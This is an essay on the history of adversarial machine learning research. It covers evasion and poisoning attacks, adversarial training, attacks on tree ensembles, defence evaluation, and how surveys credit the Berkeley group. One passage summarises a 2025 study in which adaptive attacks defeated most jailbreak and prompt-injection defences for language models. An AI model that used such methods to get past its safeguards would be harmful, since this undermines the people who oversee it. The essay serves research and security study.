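The Berkeley group had anticipated part of this. They had described evasion as a search for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, and had shown that the attacker does not need to reconstruct the model. They had also discussed Graham-Cumming's second spam filter, an early form of the substitute attack. But their query algorithms did not use gradients, and in their work on evasion they did not predict that highly accurate classifiers would fail on changes nobody can see. When the set of blocked inputs is convex, their search returns an input with one feature changed, perhaps by a lot, whereas the changes to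 photographs were tiny and spread over many pixels. They did not predict transfer either. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples transfer between networks that nobody had tried to make alike, whereas Graham-Cumming's second filter was a deliberate imitation of its target.

### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training generates altered inputs during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Dalvi and colleagues had done something related with their spam filter in 2004, and Biggio and colleagues suggested adding attack samples to the training set. Szegedy and colleagues tried it on networks, but optimising each altered image took a lot of computation. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical by computing the gradient once per image and shifting every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that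 increased the model's error.

Aleksander Madry and colleagues later put the attacker directly into the learner's objective. Instead of minimising the total error on the training examples, the learner minimises

Σ max ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), with the maximum taken over every change δ of size at most ε

In practice they approximated the maximum with a multi-step gradient attack. On a standard set of small colour photographs, their 2017 network correctly classified about 87% of unaltered images and about 46% of images altered by a strong attack. An ordinary network gets almost none of the altered images right.

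Joseph's later work on adversarial training, *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015), studied a different kind of model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a pixel is darker than 0.4, and ends at a leaf with a number. A small change to a pixel either crosses one of these thresholds or has no effect, so the attacker has no gradient to follow.

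They developed two attacks. The exact one translates the model into a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which good solvers exist. Each threshold question becomes a yes-or-no variable. Constraints keep the answers consistent and require the total score to change sign, and the solver finds the smallest change to the input that satisfies them. The researchers proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so presumably no fast method works on every ensemble, but the solver worked on ordinary ones. The faster, approximate attack repeatedly changes whichever single feature moves the score most.

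Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, using 11,876 training images and 1,990 test images. They compared how easily each model could be fooled on 100 images that all seven classified correctly, measuring the alterations by the number of pixels changed, the total change, the straight-line distance and the largest change to any pixel. The two tree ensembles had error rates of only 0.20% and 0.25%, but they were the easiest to fool on every measure. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to networks behaving too much like linear functions. Tree ensembles are extremely nonlinear, so that can't be the whole explanation.

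To harden the trees, Kantchelian and colleagues used a method they called adversarial boosting. Boosting, the usual training method, adds one tree at a time to correct the errors of the existing ones. Before each of 1,000 rounds, they generated an altered copy of every training image, with up to 28 pixels changed to fool the current model, and added the copies to the training data with their correct labels. In all, they trained the model on more than 11 million altered images. Its error rate fell from 0.25% to 0.20%, although the trees also had to be deeper and the researchers had tuned all the models on the test images.

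The hardened model took more altered pixels to fool than any other model, but on the remaining three measures it was easier to fool than the original trees. Its weakness on those three measures is also more certain than its strength on the first. The solver could not finish on the hardened model within a day, so the authors ran it for an hour and reported the smallest change it had found. A smaller change may exist, in which case the hardened model is easier to fool than reported.

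The training protected the model against an attacker who changes a few pixels by any amount, but made it more vulnerable to one who changes many pixels slightly. This is probably the clearest evidence in Joseph's work that the attacker needs to be specified. Later researchers included the attacker more directly in the training of decision trees. In *TREANT*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) started from a formal threat model and chose each split in a tree to minimise the error under attack. On three public datasets, their ensembles were accurate and nearly insensitive to the specified attacks.

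### The Berkeley agenda of 2017

Joseph and thirteen colleagues wrote *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song et al., 2017), a research agenda that lists adversarial learning as the fifth of nine directions. They wrote that there were "no effective solutions to protect against evasion attacks", an assessment at least as pessimistic as that of the 2011 survey. They asked researchers to find out why adversarial examples are so easy to find, which defences might work, alone or combined, and how to evaluate defences systematically.

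Much of the rest concerns the systems around the model. Stoica and colleagues wanted systems to record the source of each piece of data, so that operators could trace a fraudulent source, remove its influence and redo the affected decisions. In a separate item on robust decisions, they asked for systems that flag unfamiliar inputs and then take a safe default action or hand over to a person. These proposals fit Joseph's background in computer systems, but most of his co-authors would have had equal reason to make them.

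The 2011 statement about proven defences is now out of date in a narrow sense. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed that if a classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote, then with high confidence no change below a calculated size can alter the answer. This is a form of the randomisation that Huang and colleagues had suggested, but the guarantee covers only small changes measured by straight-line distance.

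### Do researchers specify the attacker?

By 2018 most papers on adversarial examples stated a threat model, usually that the attacker may change each pixel by a small amount. That year Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that this attacker rarely resembles a real one. Stoica and colleagues had given the example of a stop sign altered so slightly that people still read it correctly while a self-driving car classifies it as a yield sign, but someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Gilmer and colleagues did not object to using small changes to study how models generalise, but they wanted claims about security to start from what an actual attacker can do, as the Berkeley group had done in its work on spam.

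Defences were also hard to evaluate. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. They broke six of these completely and one partly. Biggio and colleagues had seen the same effect in 2013, when neural networks looked safe because their scores were flat. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini and colleagues advised researchers to state the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and to test each defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed by someone who knows how the defence works. The Berkeley group had asked for a similar description of the attacker, and had also assumed that the attacker knows the algorithm.

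The advice is harder to apply to language models. An attacker can usually write any text, so limiting the size of the change makes little sense, and the problem is closer to spam than to altered photographs. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, a test of twelve defences against prompts that make a model ignore its safety training or follow instructions planted by an outsider. Most of the defences were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

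## How histories of the field credit the Berkeley work

Papers on attacks against deep networks often treat the work of Szegedy and colleagues, presented at a conference in 2014, as the start of the subject. In *Wild Patterns*, posted in 2017 and published in a journal in 2018, Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli of the University of Cagliari argued that the field was about ten years older and that researchers working on deep networks had been rediscovering earlier findings. Their survey also gives the Berkeley group more credit than most other histories do.

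### The case against 2014

Biggio and Roli dated the first work in the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied how spammers get past linear filters. Lowd and Meek followed soon after. In Biggio and Roli's view, the disguised spam messages in these papers were already adversarial examples.

Their evidence for rediscovery consists of newer results that resemble older ones:

- Adversarial training of deep networks resembles the method of Dalvi and colleagues, who retrained a spam filter on simulated attacks.
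- Researchers broke distillation, a defence that hides a network's gradients, by attacking a substitute model. Biggio and colleagues had used substitutes in 2013.
- Madry and colleagues attacked networks by taking repeated gradient steps within a fixed limit, as Biggio and colleagues had done against other classifiers.
- Carlini and Wagner broke several defences with attacks that push an input well past the decision boundary. The 2013 attack also did this.

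The resemblances are real, but three of the four older results are Biggio's own. None comes from the Berkeley group, although Nelson co-authored the 2013 paper. The argument about rediscovery therefore mostly concerns work that the Cagliari group did first.

Biggio and Roli's timeline uses the dates of peer-reviewed publication, which puts Biggio's gradient attack in 2013 and Szegedy's in 2014. But Szegedy and colleagues had released their paper in 2013, so the two were less than a year apart. The case for an earlier start date depends much more on the work on spam filters and poisoned training data from 2004 to 2010 than on this gap.

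Biggio and Roli conceded that they and Szegedy's group had started from different premises. Biggio and Roli had wanted to evade detectors, while Szegedy and colleagues were trying to interpret what a network had learned. Szegedy's group had expected that changing a network's answer would require visible changes to an object or its background, and were surprised when it did not. Biggio and Roli noted that Ian Goodfellow, one of Szegedy's co-authors, had explained this difference in a talk, and they thanked him for feedback on their timeline. Their introduction described the rediscovered results as "well-known phenomena" that the field had largely explored before. Later in the survey, they wrote more cautiously that the rediscovered results were already known "to some extent", which seems closer to the truth. The methods had clear precedents, but nobody had yet shown that invisible changes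 could fool highly accurate image classifiers.

### What Biggio and Roli credit to Berkeley

Biggio and Roli called the 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues "famous". They credited the group with asking, more broadly than earlier researchers had, whether machine learning is suitable where there are adversaries. They also credited the group with classifying attacks on both training and the trained model and suggesting countermeasures.

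Their own threat model builds on the taxonomy in the Berkeley papers of 2006, 2010 and 2011. They added a distinction between attackers who want any wrong answer and those who want a particular one. This distinction hardly matters for a spam filter, which has only two possible answers, but it does for a system that recognises many kinds of object. They also described the attacker's possible knowledge in more detail and expressed the choice of attack as an optimisation problem.

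They listed the Berkeley attacks on the fixed-radius detector, SpamBayes and the traffic monitor among the earliest examples of poisoning. They also included a 2006 attack by James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song on software that generates signatures for detecting malware. They cited the 2011 survey by Huang and colleagues for the idea that learning algorithms should explicitly account for an attacker. They described the Berkeley work on query strategies, along with Lowd and Meek's, as pioneering research on attackers who can only observe a model's answers.

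Histories of the field mostly credit evasion attacks to researchers outside the Berkeley group. Biggio and Roli credited the first systematic attacks on linear classifiers to Dalvi and colleagues and to Lowd and Meek, and gradient attacks on nonlinear classifiers to their own group. This fits the Berkeley group's focus on poisoning.

### How far to trust their account

Biggio and Roli had a stake in the earlier start date, because it makes their work part of the field's foundation. One or both of them wrote or edited about a quarter of the survey's 125 references.

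Biggio and Roli also had close ties to the people they were crediting. Roli organised the 2012 Dagstuhl workshop with Joseph. Biggio visited the University of Tübingen in 2011 to work on poisoning, and then published with Nelson on poisoning and evasion. Nelson and Rubinstein wrote a 2014 book chapter with Biggio and Roli. Roli later endorsed the Berkeley group's book, whose acknowledgements thank him and Biggio.

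None of this makes the history wrong, since anyone can check when a paper appeared and what it contains. Readers should probably put less weight on words like "famous" and on which resemblances the history lists.

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), one of the papers that Biggio and Roli said implicitly accept the wrong start date, cites both the 2006 and 2010 articles by Barreno and colleagues, as well as Biggio's work on evasion and poisoning. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), another survey from before *Wild Patterns*, cites the 2006 Berkeley paper and Kearns and Li's theorem. At least some researchers working on deep networks therefore knew the older literature, and Biggio and Roli's complaint is fairer as a criticism of what the newer papers emphasised than of what they cited.

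Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that work on defending against small changes had mostly developed without close connections to earlier security research. They exempted some papers on spam, malware and network intrusion from their criticism of the field. They also described their taxonomy as an extension of the Berkeley group's "exploratory attack" framework. The Berkeley version was more general in one respect, because it let the attacker and defender assign a different cost to each kind of error, while Gilmer and colleagues counted an attack only as a success or a failure.

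### Workshops before 2014

The strongest evidence that a field existed before 2014 is that its researchers already met regularly. In 2007, Pavel Laskov and Richard Lippmann organised a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They then edited a 2010 special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*. The Berkeley group's article *The security of machine learning* comes directly after their introduction.

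Biggio and Roli considered the most important of these events to be AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security that reached its tenth edition in 2017. Huang and colleagues presented their survey at the fourth workshop, in 2011.

Joseph had a more direct role in a workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts week-long computer science meetings. He organised it with Laskov, Roli and Tygar, and Nelson coordinated it. It ran from 9 to 14 September 2012, though Biggio and Roli date it to 2013, the year its proceedings appeared. Schloss Dagstuhl's page for the workshop, *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*, lists 29 participants, including Biggio, Rubinstein, Lowd and Lippmann but none of the seven people who wrote the Szegedy paper.

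The workshop participants discussed why security practitioners were reluctant to use machine learning. They wanted methods that people could understand and trust, and ways for human operators to guide the learning and catch unintended results. They also asked for a proper definition of a secure learner and for benchmarks to measure security. According to the workshop report by Joseph, Laskov and colleagues (2013), the programme included 22 invited talks on subjects ranging from data sanitisation to attackers' use of learning.

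### The Dagstuhl manifesto

The organisers and Nelson also published a 30-page manifesto. Joseph is its first author, but this doesn't show that he led the writing, because the four organisers appear in alphabetical order, followed by Nelson.

In *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2013), Joseph, Laskov and colleagues wrote that there had been little research on learning methods with "provable robustness guarantees", and they made new formal approaches with such guarantees a priority. They also listed open problems in established security uses of learning, such as detecting attacks and analysing malicious software.

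The manifesto also suggested looking beyond computer security, at social media spam, plagiarism, authorship identification, copyright enforcement and sentiment analysis. It included computer vision, but mainly for biometrics such as face or fingerprint recognition. The organisers saw that attacks on vision systems could matter, but they do not seem to have expected ordinary object recognition to become the field's main subject.

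Biggio and Roli cited the manifesto for several ways of keeping information from an attacker. A defender could collect training data at varying times and places, use classifiers that are hard to reverse-engineer, deny access to the classifier or its data, or randomise the classifier's answers. The Berkeley group had already discussed defences that overlap with the last two.

Ten years after the call for guarantees, Biggio, Carlini and colleagues wrote in *Security of Machine Learning*, the report of a 2022 Dagstuhl seminar, that most defences still relied on heuristics and had no formal guarantees about how they would perform in real use. Laskov helped organise both meetings, but the executive summary of the 2022 report does not mention the earlier one. The summary dates powerful attacks on mainstream learning algorithms to the early 2010s, which fits Biggio's attacks better than the SpamBayes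 experiments of 2008.

### The 2019 book

Joseph, Nelson and colleagues brought the Berkeley research together in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published by Cambridge University Press. The book follows their taxonomy. Its introduction includes a short chronology of the field. One part then covers causative attacks on the fixed-radius detector, SpamBayes and the traffic monitor. Another covers exploratory attacks, with chapters on privacy and on evading classifiers with few queries. The last part discusses open problems.

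The book includes some variations that the group's best-known papers left out. The chapter on the fixed-radius detector includes the case where the detector discards old data, as many real detectors would. The SpamBayes chapter reports tests of an integrity attack called pseudospam as well as the attacks that block legitimate mail. The privacy chapter starts with actual leaks, such as the release of AOL users' search records, and covers how useful a support vector machine can remain under differential privacy.

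The book gives little space to deep networks. Lippmann mentions its analysis of "surprising weaknesses in deep learning systems" in his endorsement, but deep networks appear in no chapter or section title. By 2019 most research on adversarial examples concerned deep networks, so the book is better as a full account of the Berkeley programme than as a guide to the field at the time.

The book's acknowledgements also show that some of the authors received support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on risks from AI and other powerful technologies. The institute's page on *Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* lists a recommended grant of $98,532 to Rubinstein at the University of Melbourne. The institute posted the page in February 2023, but the acknowledgements show that its support began earlier.

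Rubinstein planned to build software that would test learning systems for vulnerabilities. He would express evasion and poisoning as optimisation problems and help solve them with automatic differentiation, which computes gradients directly from a program's code. The proposal's examples are conventional, such as advertising, credit risk, health data and electricity grids. The grant shows that an AI safety funder considered this kind of security research worth supporting, but it isn't evidence that Joseph, whom the page does not mention, shared the institute's concerns about advanced AI.

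### Other histories

Surveys that concentrate on deep networks usually credit the Berkeley group with the taxonomy. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) dates the field from work by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and criticizes recent papers on deep networks for leaving out earlier work, much as Biggio and Roli did. It credits Barreno and colleagues with a taxonomy broad enough to include adversarial examples. It also notes that an early spam attack might change every character in an email, while later work would allow changes to only a few. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) repeats much of this account in nearly the same words, so the two surveys should not count as separate evidence. Both appeared after *Wild Patterns* and may have drawn on it.

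*Security Matters* (2018), which also focuses on deep networks, associates the term "adversarial learning" with Lowd and Meek and "adversarial machine learning" with the Berkeley group (Huang and colleagues). *Applications of Machine Learning in Cryptography* (2019) begins its account of attacks on learning with the Berkeley papers of 2006 and 2010, including the SpamBayes example. One of its sentences matches the abstract of the Dagstuhl manifesto word for word. General encyclopedia accounts now follow a similar order, from the spam research of 2004 to the Berkeley taxonomy of 2006 and then to the gradient attacks.

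The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the group a smaller role in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which has the same main title as the Berkeley survey and book. NIST intends the taxonomy to provide standard terms for the field. The table compares the taxonomy's history of the field with Biggio and Roli's.

| | *Wild Patterns* | Vassilev and colleagues |
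|---|---|---|
| Earliest evasion attacks | Dalvi and colleagues; Lowd and Meek | Kearns and Li (1988); Dalvi and colleagues; Lowd and Meek |
| Earliest poisoning attacks | Several from 2006 to 2010, including three from Berkeley | An attack on a generator of worm signatures (2006), then SpamBayes (2008) |
| Gradient-based evasion | Biggio and colleagues; Szegedy and colleagues, independently | The same two groups, independently, both in 2013 |
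| Earlier classifications of attacks cited | Barreno and colleagues (2006, 2010); Huang and colleagues (2011) | Biggio and Roli; Suciu and colleagues |
| Berkeley defences cited | RONI; ANTIDOTE | RONI; ANTIDOTE |

Parts of the NIST history are unreliable. It classes Kearns and Li's work as evasion, although they studied an adversary who corrupts training examples, which is poisoning. The Berkeley name RONI stands for Reject On Negative Impact, but Vassilev and colleagues expand it as "Region of Non-Interest". The dictionary attack in the SpamBayes study needed only a list of common words, yet they write that the attacker knew the training data and the model. The corrections noted on NIST's publication page address none of these points.

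The most significant omission from the NIST reference list is the taxonomy. The list includes neither of the two main papers by Barreno and colleagues, nor the 2011 survey by Huang and colleagues. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by whether they damage availability, integrity or privacy, as Huang and colleagues had done. But these categories come from general computer security, so the resemblance does not prove that NIST took them from Berkeley. Vassilev and colleagues also did not try to cite everything in a field that had produced more than 11,000 papers since 2021.

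For poisoning, they followed a framework by Antonio Cinà and colleagues. At the 2022 Dagstuhl seminar, Cinà and Maura Pintor categorised poisoning as indiscriminate, targeted or backdoor. The first two terms match the Berkeley group's specificity axis, but the abstract of their talk cites nothing older than 2013, which is understandable given its length. Someone who learned the history from NIST would know the Berkeley group for an attack on a spam filter and two defences, and would find the group's taxonomy only by following the reference to Biggio and Roli.
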